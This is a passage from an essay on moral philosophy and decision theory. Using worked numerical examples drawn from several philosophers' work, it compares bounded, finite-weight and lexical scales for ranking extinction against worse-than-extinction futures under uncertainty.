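Changing the shape of the curve doesn't help either. Kosonen's general proof compares leaving Alice's welfare alone with a gamble that is equally likely to raise or lower it by a fixed amount. Suppose that leaving it alone always ranks at least as high as the gamble, however much misery there is in the background. Then each further drop of that size in total welfare must lower the score by at least as much as the drop before it. A thousand drops lower the score by at least a thousand times as much as the first, so the scale has no floor. A scale with a floor must therefore rank the gamble higher against some backgrounds. By a mirror-image argument, a scale with a ceiling must rank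 leaving her welfare alone higher against others. Alice's own preference between the two doesn't depend on how strangers are doing, so at least one of these rankings conflicts with it.

The result is closely related to a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if each person's good and the overall good both follow expected utility theory, and Ex Ante Pareto holds, then overall value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights and no limit on the number of people, that sum has no lower limit, so anyone who wants a scale with a lower limit has to reject one of Harsanyi's premises.

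### Ways out of the conflict

One reply is that misery may have a physical limit. Sandberg and Manheim (2021) note in *Limits to Value* that the reachable universe is finite, even if the whole universe is infinite. If there is a greatest possible amount of misery, the scale can be a straight line down to that point. Alice's relief then counts the same whatever happens to the crowd, so the scale does not conflict with Ex Ante Pareto.

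Kosonen answers that nobody can be certain of such a limit, and that a physical limit would be too remote to prevent the problem that motivated bounded utility. If the worst possible outcome has a depth of a trillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of it has an expected loss of about 1,000, so the tiny chance still dominates the calculation even though the scale is bounded.

Ranking populations by average welfare can also give a scale a lower limit. The average can't fall below the welfare of the worst possible life, and if that value is finite, the theory doesn't need a curve and avoids the conflict. But if nobody else exists, a village of people in agony then scores the same as a galaxy of people in equal agony. Average utilitarianism also implies the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding some people with miserable lives can be better than adding others with lives worth living. In a world of very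 happy people, adding one miserable life may lower the average less than adding many mildly happy ones.

Kosonen also considers ignoring very small probabilities instead of limiting value. She finds that this violates Ex Ante Pareto too, so the principle is not a reason to prefer either approach over the other.

A supporter of floors could reject Ex Ante Pareto. Some versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off, also violate it, and their supporters accept that. But utilitarians often use the principle to argue against prioritarians and egalitarians, and a utilitarian who adopts a floor would have to give up that argument. Prioritarians can also explain their violations by how badly off someone is, but in the example, Plan 1 ranks lower because strangers are suffering at the same time as Alice, which seems no reason to care less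 about her.

### When things are already very bad

A flattening curve always gives more misery a lower score, so if the planner knows exactly what each option will bring, the curve ranks the options in the same order as an additive scale. Truncation gives all outcomes beyond the floor the same score.

Once the planner is uncertain, however, the curve can make vast amounts of misery count for almost nothing. Suppose the good future contains ten billion happy lives of 80 years each, and F is 10. An outcome with an m of 400 then contains the equivalent of four trillion lives, each as bad as a happy one is good. Its value is so close to the lower limit of −10 that making it a trillion times as bad would lower that value by only about 4 × 10^−17. That is about the value of 18 minutes of one person's happy life in an otherwise empty world.

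Kosonen describes a trade of this kind, which she credits to the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. There are two options, and the outcome of each depends on a coin toss. Under the first, heads brings a large number of unhappy lives and tails brings one person a lollipop. Under the second, heads brings a far larger number of unhappy lives and tails brings two people lollipops. If the value of the first option's unhappy lives is already close enough to the lower limit, the second option ranks higher. Kosonen calls this implication ethically untenable.

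A lower limit can also favor extreme gambles when the world is already terrible. Suppose F is 10 and the current total has an m of 50, which gives it a value of −9.93. A planner can leave things alone or take a gamble that is equally likely to add enough happiness to bring the total up to 0 or to multiply the misery by a million. The gamble is worth −5, so the planner takes it. On an additive scale, the planner would refuse the gamble if a loss would more than double the misery. MacAskill considers any meaningful lower limit implausible because of cases like these.

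A much lower floor would help with such cases. With a floor at −1,000,000, an increase in m from 400 to 800 would count for almost its full weight. But a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome near the floor would then have an expected loss of about 1, which is 50 times Risk A's. No value of F avoids both problems, because any floor low enough to count most of the suffering in the worst outcomes also lets tiny probabilities of those outcomes strongly affect the expected loss.

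### Misery elsewhere in the universe

In the Alice example, the ranking of the plans depended on people whom neither plan affected. A ranking can also depend on people long dead. Kosonen compares two projects, one that would create very many happy lives if humanity's past was great, which is likely, and another that would create a few if the past was mediocre, which is unlikely. On a scale with a ceiling, a great past already puts the total near the top, so the many extra lives add very little, and the project with the smaller and less likely benefit can rank higher.

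Similarly, on a scale with a floor, a project to relieve suffering that would work only if the past was terrible could rank below a much weaker one that would work only if the past was tolerable. A discovery about prehistoric suffering could therefore change which of today's projects should receive money.

The size of the universe might make these limits irrelevant in practice. If value is bounded for the universe as a whole, and humanity can change only a tiny part of it, the relevant stretch of the curve may be almost straight. MacAskill argues this for upper limits. The idea also has support from Tarsney and Thomas (2020), who prove in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that several theories that don't simply add up welfare come to agree with additive ones when enough other beings exist whom our choices don't affect.

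Average utilitarianism shows how this works. If the only beings in existence are ten billion people with a welfare of −1, the average is −1, and it stays at −1 if there are a trillion of them. Now add an unaffected background of 10^15 beings with an average welfare of 0. The ten billion miserable people bring the overall average to about −0.00001, and a trillion bring it to about −0.001. A hundred times as many victims now count for about a hundred times as much. In general, if the background contains N beings with average welfare a, adding n beings with welfare w changes the average by

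n(w − a) / (N + n).

When N is much larger than n, this is close to n(w − a)/N, which is proportional to the number of beings added. Average utilitarianism then behaves like critical-level utilitarianism, with the background's average as the critical level.

But N has to be large compared with the population at stake. If 10^18 people are miserable, the average falls to −0.999, and doubling their number lowers it only to −0.9995, so the scale is again insensitive near its lower limit.

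Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations are at least much larger than the present and near-future human population. Trillions of vertebrates and quintillions of insects and other animals are alive at any time. They also reject shrinking the background by ignoring it when making decisions or by giving animals less weight. Even so, life on Earth may be too small a background for the largest possible futures. They cite Bostrom's estimate that an interstellar civilisation could support at least 10^32 century-long lives. If a quintillion insects had been born every year for 500 million years, the total would be 5 × 10^26, or five millionths of that number. Only life elsewhere in the universe could make an average view nearly additive about dystopias of that size.

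These theorems concern which outcomes are better, whereas a curve applied to total welfare leaves that order alone and changes only the ranking of gambles. For gambles, a large background may or may not help, depending on the shape of the curve. Compare the earlier curve with one that flattens more slowly,

value = −Fm / (F + m).

Both curves have a floor at −10 when F is 10. If nothing else exists and the good future is worth 1, Risk B can't rank above Risk A on either curve. Suppose instead that the rest of the universe contains misery equal in size to 1,000 good futures, and nobody can affect it. On the slower curve, the break-even m is then about 19.4, almost the same as on a scale with no floor. On the earlier curve, the worse outcome never counts for more than about 10.5 times the loss from extinction, so Risk A ranks higher however large m is.

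The difference arises because the slower curve becomes straighter as the background grows. The earlier curve bends just as much relative to its slope wherever it starts, so it is nearly straight only over changes much smaller than F. MacAskill's argument is therefore most reliable when the limit is vast compared with anything humanity can do, but such a limit would do little to restrain Risk B.

A floor could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. MacAskill objects that such views violate stochastic dominance. Suppose a distant galaxy is equally likely to be empty, worth 0, or miserable, worth −10. A project on Earth would produce −10 here if the galaxy is empty and +10 if it is miserable. The universe's total is equally likely to be 0 or −10 with or without the project. But if scores for human-caused harm level off towards −10 and scores for human-caused good level off towards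 1, the project scores about −2.7 and doing nothing scores 0. The project would still score below doing nothing even if it also made every possible total slightly better.

### A ceiling with no floor

*No Easy Eutopia*, the essay Moorhouse and MacAskill co-wrote for Forethought's *Better Futures* series, compares these views on a scale that sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1. A future is "mostly-great" if it scores above 0.5. The essay illustrates three utilitarian views with values for the worst feasible future and for "common-sense utopia", a very good future confined to our solar system.

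| Future | No limits | Limits at both ends | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

Common-sense utopia scores almost nothing on the unbounded view because the best feasible future would use resources from some 20 billion galaxies. With an upper limit, those extra galaxies add little value, so utopia in one solar system gets most of the way to 1. The upper limit also shrinks the gap between extinction and a good future. Because depth is measured in units of that gap, every outcome below extinction becomes deeper. Without a lower limit to offset this, the worst feasible future falls from −1 to −10,000.

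With a lower limit that low, a 0.01% chance of the worst feasible future cancels out a 99.99% chance of the best. Forethought warns that views with an upper limit and either no lower limit or a very low one may therefore favour extinction. An exception is if aliens would settle our part of the universe in our absence and be even more likely than us to create something terrible.

How a view treats mixed futures depends on whether it counts goods and bads jointly or separately. Joint counting subtracts the bads from the goods and applies the curve to the result, while separate counting applies a curve to each and then adds the two values. With limits of 10 in both directions and curves of the same form as before, a future with 100 units of good and 50 of bad scores 9.9 under joint counting, close to the maximum. It scores about 0.07 under separate counting, almost the same as extinction, because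 the values of the goods and the bads are both near their limits and nearly cancel out. If the limit for bads is 20 instead, the future scores −8.4 under separate counting, well below extinction, although it contains twice as much good as bad.

Joint counting has what Forethought calls a "scale tipping" problem. If millions of galaxies of goods and bads balanced exactly, the whole future would be worth 0. Adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would then raise the score to 0.8, while adding a comparable hell instead would put the future well below extinction. It seems strange for one solar system to matter so much when millions of galaxies are full of happiness and suffering.

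Separate counting avoids this, but it can make small amounts of suffering decisive. Suppose common-sense utopia around one star reaches at least half of the upper limit, and goods and bads have equal limits. A civilisation that spans all 10^22 reachable stars and devotes one part in 10^22 of its resources to bads then has one star system's worth of them. Those bads cancel at least half of the greatest possible value of the goods, so the future is not mostly great.

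A floor much closer to 0 than the ceiling has the opposite effect. MacAskill calls this combination entirely implausible. To see why, suppose goods have a limit of 100 and bads a limit of 10, and we keep adding batches of 1 unit of good and 10 of bad.

| Batches | Units of good | Units of bad | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | −5.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | −6.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | −0.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | +53 |

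The future gets worse at first. Once the total negative value of bad things has almost reached its lower limit, each further batch of happiness and suffering adds more value than it removes, so a future with ten times as much suffering as happiness ends up ranked far above extinction.

Forethought suggests that the least implausible kind of bounded view counts goods and bads separately and has no meaningful lower limit. A dystopia could always be twice as bad if it were larger or its suffering more intense. The view's upper limit prevents tiny chances of paradise from dominating decisions, but a tiny chance of a large enough hell can still dominate them. People who find that result easier to accept for hell than for paradise may not mind. But a planner who uses this view to rank worse-than-extinction risks has the same problems as with any other scale without a lower limit.

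Uncertainty about which view is right can also undo the effect of a floor. Forethought compares a safety-focused option with an upside-focused one. The first has a 5% chance of the best feasible future, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The second has a 70% chance of the best feasible future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If the dystopia is the worst feasible future, the values in the table give these results:

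| View | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Limits at both ends | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| Upper limit only | 0.77 | −999.3 |

Suppose a planner averages the scores from the three views, weighted by their credence in each. With equal credence in each view, the upside-focused option scores about −333. Even a 0.06% credence in the view with only an upper limit would lower that option's score to that of extinction. With this method, a lower limit prevents extreme conclusions only if the planner is almost certain that there should be one.

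The method assumes that the best feasible future is better than extinction by the same amount on all three views, an assumption Forethought calls arbitrary. Another method gives each view's values the same statistical spread, and the safety-focused option then comes out only slightly ahead. A third compares the views in pairs by finding value differences that are plausibly the same on both, and it strongly favours the upside-focused option.

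## Ranking some outcomes below extinction at any probability

On every scale described so far, with or without a floor, a terrible outcome can rank below extinction if it is sufficiently less likely. Some people think that certain outcomes, such as a galaxy full of torture, should never lose priority because they are improbable. They can put these outcomes in a lexical category, which means that no quantity or probability of lesser harm can outweigh any difference within the category. The name comes from dictionary order, in which "azure" comes before "baby" because of their first letters, and later letters matter only when the first ones are the same.

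### An ordered pair in place of a number

A lexical scale describes each risk with two numbers. The first is the probability of an outcome in the worst category. The second is the expected loss, where extinction and the worst outcomes both count as a loss of 1. The risk with the higher first number is greater, and the second numbers matter only if the first are equal.

Risk A, a 2% chance of extinction, becomes (0, 0.02). Risk B, a 0.1% chance of an outcome in the worst category, becomes (0.001, 0.001). Risk B is greater because its first number is more than 0. It would still be greater if its probability fell to one in a trillion, or (10^−12, 10^−12), even if Risk A were certain extinction, or (0, 1). A planner who used this scale would therefore have to accept certain extinction if that were the only way to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of the worst category. Maxipok, by contrast, gives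 no weight to the difference between extinction and anything worse.

Giving the worst outcomes a value of minus infinity erases differences in probability. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Martin Smith, 2025) gives the example of a doctor choosing between three drugs that would each cure a fatal disease. The chance of a deadly reaction is 20% with the first drug, 1% with the second and one in 100 million with the third. If a death is infinitely bad, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity, and the doctor may as well pick the first. With ordered pairs, the first entry is the chance of death, which is 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 for the three drugs, so the third is clearly best.

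The first entry can also measure the expected amount of extreme suffering instead of its probability, and the two measures can rank risks differently. A 1% chance of one tortured galaxy is a thousand times as probable as a 0.001% chance of 10,000 tortured galaxies, but it has a tenth of the expected amount (0.01 galaxies against 0.1). Using probability alone treats all outcomes in the category as equally bad, as the top category of a survey scale does. Within the worst category, using expected amounts brings back the problems of an unbounded scale, including averages that don't exist.

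### The axiom that fails

A lexical scale breaks only one of the standard conditions of expected utility theory, Continuity. If a good future is better than extinction and extinction is better than a hellish future, Continuity requires some gamble between the good and hellish futures to be exactly as good as extinction. No such gamble exists on a lexical scale, because any chance of the hellish future, however small, makes the gamble worse than extinction, and removing that chance leaves only the good future, which is better than extinction. The formula for depth, m = q / (1 − q), fails for the same reason. The person requires the chance of the good future, q, to be 1, so the formula divides by zero.

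The other conditions still hold. A planner can rank any two options, and the rankings never form a cycle. Independence also holds, so mixing each risk with the same third risk leaves their order unchanged. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a planner faces one of the original risks or a third risk of (0.4, 0.5). The average is (0.2, 0.26) with Risk A and (0.2005, 0.2505) with Risk B. Risk B is still greater, because averaging preserves the order of the first entries.

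The mathematician Melvin Hausner developed this theory in detail in 1954. Smith explains that someone who gives up Continuity but keeps the other conditions still ranks options by expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers (a vector) instead of one number. The person averages each entry separately and then compares the lists in dictionary order. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* gives a more direct derivation of the same kind of ranking. The list can have more than two entries, such as torture first, extinction second and money third.

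The second entry is less fixed than an ordinary utility, because an analyst can add any multiple of the first entry to it without changing a ranking. The second entries matter only between options whose first entries are equal, and those options all receive the same addition. A hellish future can therefore count as a loss of 1 or 1,000 in the second entry without affecting the ranking.

Researchers have used similar scales outside the study of extinction. *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* applies the idea to severe environmental harms such as catastrophic climate change.

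### Why severe suffering might come first

Support for lexical priority often comes from simple cases. Smith notes that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson called it "obviously true" that no number of mild headaches outweighs a life. If that is right, it seems at least as plausible that no number of headaches outweighs a life of torture. Claiming that extinction can't outweigh a life of torture either is a much larger step.

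One could argue for that step from the victims' point of view. Other people's happiness does nothing for a person in agony, who at the worst moments might refuse to continue in return for anything that could come later. Simon Knutsson (2025) makes a related argument from the ethics of risk in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*. He thinks that exposing other people to a risk of extreme suffering needs a justification, and that larger benefits to someone else are not enough. The risk is harder to justify if the people exposed to it haven't consented, if the benefit goes to others, or if the benefit is "pure", meaning that it doesn't reduce anything bad.

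Speeding to hospital with a badly injured stranger slightly increases the risk to pedestrians. Knutsson thinks this is right if it offers a good chance of sparing the stranger chronic pain, but that it would be wrong to drive the same way merely to make somebody's pleasure more intense. Settling space to create happy lives seems to him more like the second case. A happy future and a miserable one would probably contain different people, so those who suffered would never have had a chance at the happiness that justified the risk.

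Knutsson's main claim about priorities is that measures to prevent extinction or create positive value should generally also reduce the risk of large-scale severe suffering, or at least not increase it. The hypothetical trade that halves the chance of extinction but raises the chance of something worse from 0.1% to 1% would fail this test. Knutsson doesn't consider the absence of future happiness a disaster, or a lifeless planet a problem that needs fixing. He would treat extinction through mass death roughly like any other involuntary mass death, with ten billion deaths worse than ten million because there are more of them.

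Under these claims, Risk B can rank first without a lexical category. Suppose extinction kills eight billion people, and each victim of a miserable future is at least as badly off as someone who dies. If only victims count, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected victims. A 0.1% chance of a miserable future means more expected victims than that if the future contains over 160 billion victims, which is a small number for a civilisation that has settled other planets.

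Knutsson treats trade-offs as matters of degree and doesn't state a lexical ranking. The more extreme suffering a project risks, the more problematic he finds it. He says that if a species has value beyond its individual members, that value would have to be weighed against the risk of extreme suffering. A lexical scale would make this weighing unnecessary. He rejects the objection that work on s-risks neglects people who are suffering now, but he wants significant resources to go to present suffering. Where he can, he looks for measures that serve several aims. For example, helping the victims of an aggressive war recover and defend themselves relieves suffering now and may discourage later wars.

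Knutsson's points about consent are harder to turn into an absolute rule. Doing nothing about extinction risks also exposes people to a danger they haven't agreed to. He suggests that some omissions may count for less than actions, though he doesn't rely on this. And since future people can't consent to anything, a ban on imposing any risk of extreme suffering without consent would rule out almost any policy with long-run effects.

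### When lesser harms never decide anything

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Michael Huemer argues that every lexical view has this kind of trouble with uncertainty. Suppose a government can fund a vaccine that would save a million lives. A healthier population will have different children, inventions and leaders, so the vaccine will slightly change the chance of a permanent dictatorship that tortures its subjects. If the government's best estimate is that the vaccine raises that chance by one in a quadrillion, the lexical scale ranks letting the million people die as better than saving them, and it would do the same for a billion people.

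Almost every decision has some remote effect on the worst category, so the second entries would hardly ever matter. A planner would choose between hospitals, flood defences and even ways of preventing extinction according to those remote effects.

A defender might reply that the first entries are equal because nobody knows whether the vaccine makes a dictatorship more or less likely. This seems reasonable for a trivial choice, such as between two breakfast cereals. But the entries have to be exactly equal, and even one weak reason to expect an effect in one direction would make them unequal.

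Huemer's own example concerns a lexical category of goods. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. If so, and if any chance of a masterpiece also outweighs any quantity of lesser goods, a donor should support an art school instead of helping people whose lives are barely worth living. Paying anyone to make art has some chance of producing a masterpiece, so funding art could absorb all the charitable money in the world.

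The opposite approach gives the worst category priority only when an outcome in it is certain to occur. Because nothing about the far future is certain, Risk B would never have priority. Every ranking would depend on lesser harms, and the category would have no practical use.

Some moral theories avoid part of the difficulty by limiting their absolute prohibition to intentional harm to innocent people. A pilot can be fairly sure of what he intends, even when he can't be sure whom his bombs will hit. Huemer replies that the pilot may still be unsure whether the people he intends to harm are innocent, so the same question about probability still arises. This solution also doesn't work for a severity scale, because the scale grades outcomes, and a dystopia that nobody intended is as bad for its victims as a deliberate one.

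### Counting only chances above a threshold

The remaining possibility is to give the worst category priority only when its probability is above a threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, Risk B still outranks Risk A at a probability of 0.1%, but is ignored at one in a trillion. The planner can also ignore the vaccine's one-in-a-quadrillion effect and save the million people. Chad Lee-Stronach argues in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) that lexical theories can give satisfactory guidance about risk, and Smith builds on his approach. The planner leaves out every outcome below the threshold, scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates the ordered pairs as before.

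Ignoring probabilities below a threshold has the drawbacks already described for unbounded scales, but the abrupt change at the threshold is worse here. When an outcome's probability rises past the threshold, the outcome goes from having no weight to having priority over every lesser harm, including extinction.

Smith points out that if the planner describes the possibilities finely enough, all of them fall below the probability threshold, leaving none to include in the calculation. Lee-Stronach instead compares each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome, so at least one always remains. Smith shows that finer descriptions can still change the result.

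Smith's own solution sets the threshold using a different idea of risk, on which a possibility is negligible if it would be *abnormal*, meaning that it would need a special explanation. Suppose an unprotected visitor spends an hour in a quarantine ward and has an 80% chance of infection. The average chance for any one second is only about 0.02%, but an infection in that second would need no more explanation than an infection at some point in the hour. Splitting the hour into seconds therefore doesn't make the danger negligible. Probabilities still determine the expected values once the negligible outcomes are excluded.

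This works well for a short drive to the pharmacy, where a fatal crash would need an explanation such as failed brakes, but less well for a risk that is improbable yet normal. Suppose a computer picks one of a trillion numbers at random, and one of those numbers would trigger torture across a galaxy. Picking that number would need no more explanation than picking any other, so a planner couldn't ignore that risk and would have to choose certain extinction over letting the computer run. It is also hard to say what would count as abnormal in a civilisation a million years from now.

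Any probability threshold also needs a reason for its particular value. Christian Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives a threshold from stochastic dominance, which compares options by how likely each is to reach or exceed any given level of value. He imagines having tickets to a game on a day when he may have promised to help his friend Petunia paint her house. Keeping a real promise ranks above everything else, and breaking one ranks below everything else. If he made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5.

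Let p be the probability that he promised. Painting is certain to be worth at least 5, whereas the game is worth at least 5 with probability 1 − p. Painting is worth at least 20 with probability p, and the game with probability 1 − p. Painting therefore dominates the game when p is at least 50%.

That gives a principled threshold, but it is far too high to give Risk B priority. The derivation also requires keeping the promise to be better than any ordinary good. If keeping it were worth only 5, the game would have the better chance of reaching 20 unless the promise were certain, and painting would not dominate. Avoiding a miserable future is more like that case, because it prevents something terrible but what follows may be ordinary.

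### Two permitted acts that are forbidden together

A threshold can also make two acts acceptable separately but unacceptable together. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Michael Smith and Jackson, 2006) raises this problem with a skier who is about to kill several people, perhaps unintentionally. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier. Suppose a moral theory absolutely forbids killing someone who threatens others unintentionally, but applies the ban only when the chance that the threat is unintentional is above 5%.

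Suppose two skiers on separate slopes each threaten a different group, and each has a 4% chance of posing the threat unintentionally. The theory permits a rescuer to shoot either skier, whether or not she shoots the other. But if the two chances are independent, shooting both has a 1 − 0.96² = 7.84% chance of killing at least one person whom the theory protects. This is above 5%, so the theory forbids shooting both.

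Huemer thinks this violates a very plausible principle, that if each of two acts is right whether or not the agent does the other, doing both is right. His wording excludes cases like a bomb that is defused if either of two wires is cut but explodes if both are, because cutting one wire is right only if the other is intact. The skiers don't affect each other in this way.

The same thing can happen with catastrophes. Suppose the threshold is one in a million, and two research programmes would each save many lives but add 0.8 in a million to the chance of a permanent dystopia. Each is acceptable alone, but together they add about 1.6 in a million, which no number of lives saved can justify. Safeguards raise a similar problem. If two safeguards would each reduce the chance of dystopia by 0.8 in a million, neither has priority when considered separately, so the planner should spend the money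 on flood defences both times. Considered together, the safeguards take priority over flood defences of any size.

One reply is to apply the threshold to whole sequences of acts. Huemer tests this idea on criminal trials, with an absolute ban on punishing the innocent. If the threshold is 10% and courts convict only defendants with a 0.01% chance of being innocent, the combined risk would pass 10% at the 1,054th conviction, and the ban would forbid any more. Counting each juror's risks separately is no better, because the proof needed to convict a defendant would depend on how many trials the jurors had already sat through.

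A shared limit makes more sense for global catastrophes than for trials, since a permanent dystopia would affect everyone, whoever caused it. Countries could treat the acceptable chance as a common budget, as some people propose for carbon emissions. But if Risk B already has a probability of 0.1%, it is a thousand times larger than a budget of one in a million. The limit would then forbid every act that added anything to the risk, which brings back the problem of the vaccine.

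Huemer also considers limiting the risk to each *person*. This would permit a justice system that almost certainly punishes somebody unjustly, provided no particular person runs a large risk. His counterexample is a soldier who can end a just war either by shooting a man who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by destroying one of ten cities, chosen at random by a computer, which would certainly kill a million innocent people. With a limit of 10% per person, the soldier must destroy the city. Such a limit would protect especially poorly against dystopias, because their victims may not exist yet and nobody can say who they will be.

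### A chain of slightly milder outcomes

The worst category would need a boundary even if every outcome were certain. If it included everything worse than extinction, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a future barely worse than extinction would rank as worse than certain extinction. A more plausible lexical view reserves the category for extreme suffering and keeps mildly bad futures on the ordinary scale.

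In their work on value superiority, the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz show why such a boundary is awkward. In one version of the argument, a million people suffer torture with an intensity of 100. In the next outcome, the pain is 1% weaker but 10% more people suffer it. Most of us would consider this outcome worse. After 459 such steps, about 10^25 people have pain with an intensity of about 1, equivalent to a mild headache. If each outcome is worse than the one before, the headaches are worse than the torture, which a lexical view denies.

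Requiring more than 10% extra people at each step doesn't avoid the conclusion. If *some* number of people with slightly milder pain were always enough to make the next outcome worse, we could choose a large enough number at every step and still end with headaches that outweigh the torture. A lexical view therefore implies that, somewhere in the chain, no number of people in pain only 1% weaker could outweigh a given amount of suffering. The argument assumes that "worse than" is transitive, so that if X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, X is worse than Z. Without transitivity, rankings could run in a circle, which would make a severity scale of little use.

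A defender can accept the break and try to explain it. Perhaps suffering really does change at the point where nothing offered in return would persuade the sufferer to go on. But people probably reach that point at different intensities, and it may vary from day to day for the same person.

A scale can also spread the break over many steps, so that no single step makes a dramatic difference. Suppose the badness of the most intense pain approaches a limit of 100 as the number of victims grows, with each new victim closing half of the remaining gap, and the limit falls by 1% at each milder level. One victim at the top level then counts as 50, while two at the next level count as 0.75 × 99, or about 74, so the two are worse. But seven at the top level count as about 99.2, more than any number at the next level can reach. After 69 steps the limit is just below 50, so from there on no number of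 victims can outweigh even one at the top level.

Since all these values are finite, a small enough chance of torture can still count for less than a certain headache. This removes the vaccine problem, but the ranking no longer holds at every probability. Each new victim also matters less than the one before. Smith objects to a similar treatment of headaches because it places different values on different people's wellbeing.

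Another reply is that the boundary is vague. Some people are tall and others aren't, but no exact height separates them. Similarly, the chain may contain a break without any fact about which step it falls on. This makes the break easier to believe, but a planner still wouldn't know how to treat the cases in between. If the planner thinks there is a 1% chance that an outcome belongs in the worst category, and treats that like any other 1% chance, avoiding the outcome takes priority over avoiding certain extinction. In practice, the planner would then treat every outcome as part of the category unless they were certain it didn't belong there.

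### A very large finite weight

Huemer recommends a finite weight instead. If a consideration has weight W when it certainly applies, it has weight p × W when its probability is p. W can be enormous, so a person can still believe that hardly anything outweighs extreme suffering. On a severity scale, this means giving the worst outcomes a very high but finite score.

The table shows whether Risk A, with its expected loss of 0.02, or Risk B is greater as the probability of Risk B falls.

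| Probability of Risk B | Lexical scale | Depth of a million | Depth of a billion | Depth of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | B | B | B | B |
| One in a million | B | B | B | B |
| One in a billion | B | A | B | B |
| One in a trillion | B | A | A | B |
| One in a quadrillion | B | A | A | A |

With a depth of a billion, Risk B outranks Risk A unless Risk B's probability is below about one in 50 billion. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented dystopia that precisely, so the finite and lexical scales will usually agree for any risk with a well-supported probability. Huemer asks what evidence could favour the absolute view over a moderate view that avoids the absolute view's problems with risk.

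A finite weight also removes the conflict between judging acts separately and judging them together. Suppose the benefits of each of two programmes outweigh the expected harm from the risk of dystopia it adds. The chance that at least one of them causes a dystopia can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, so the combined benefits outweigh the combined expected harm, provided the benefits add up.

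We can test whether someone holds a lexical view by asking whether they would choose certain extinction over a gamble with a one-in-a-trillion chance of the worst outcome and otherwise the good future. Anyone who refuses is treating the worst outcome as less than about a trillion times as bad as extinction, with both measured as losses from the good future. Similarly, someone who would drive to the pharmacy for a friend's headache, despite a one-in-100-million chance of killing somebody, is treating a death as at most 100 million times as bad as the headache.

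The finite view still implies that enough headaches are worse than torture. If each tortured person counts a billion times as much as a person with a headache, a million tortured people count as much as 10^15 headaches, so the 10^25 headaches at the end of the chain are far worse. People who can't accept that have a reason to keep the lexical category, but they must explain why a one-in-a-quadrillion effect shouldn't decide whether a million people get a vaccine.
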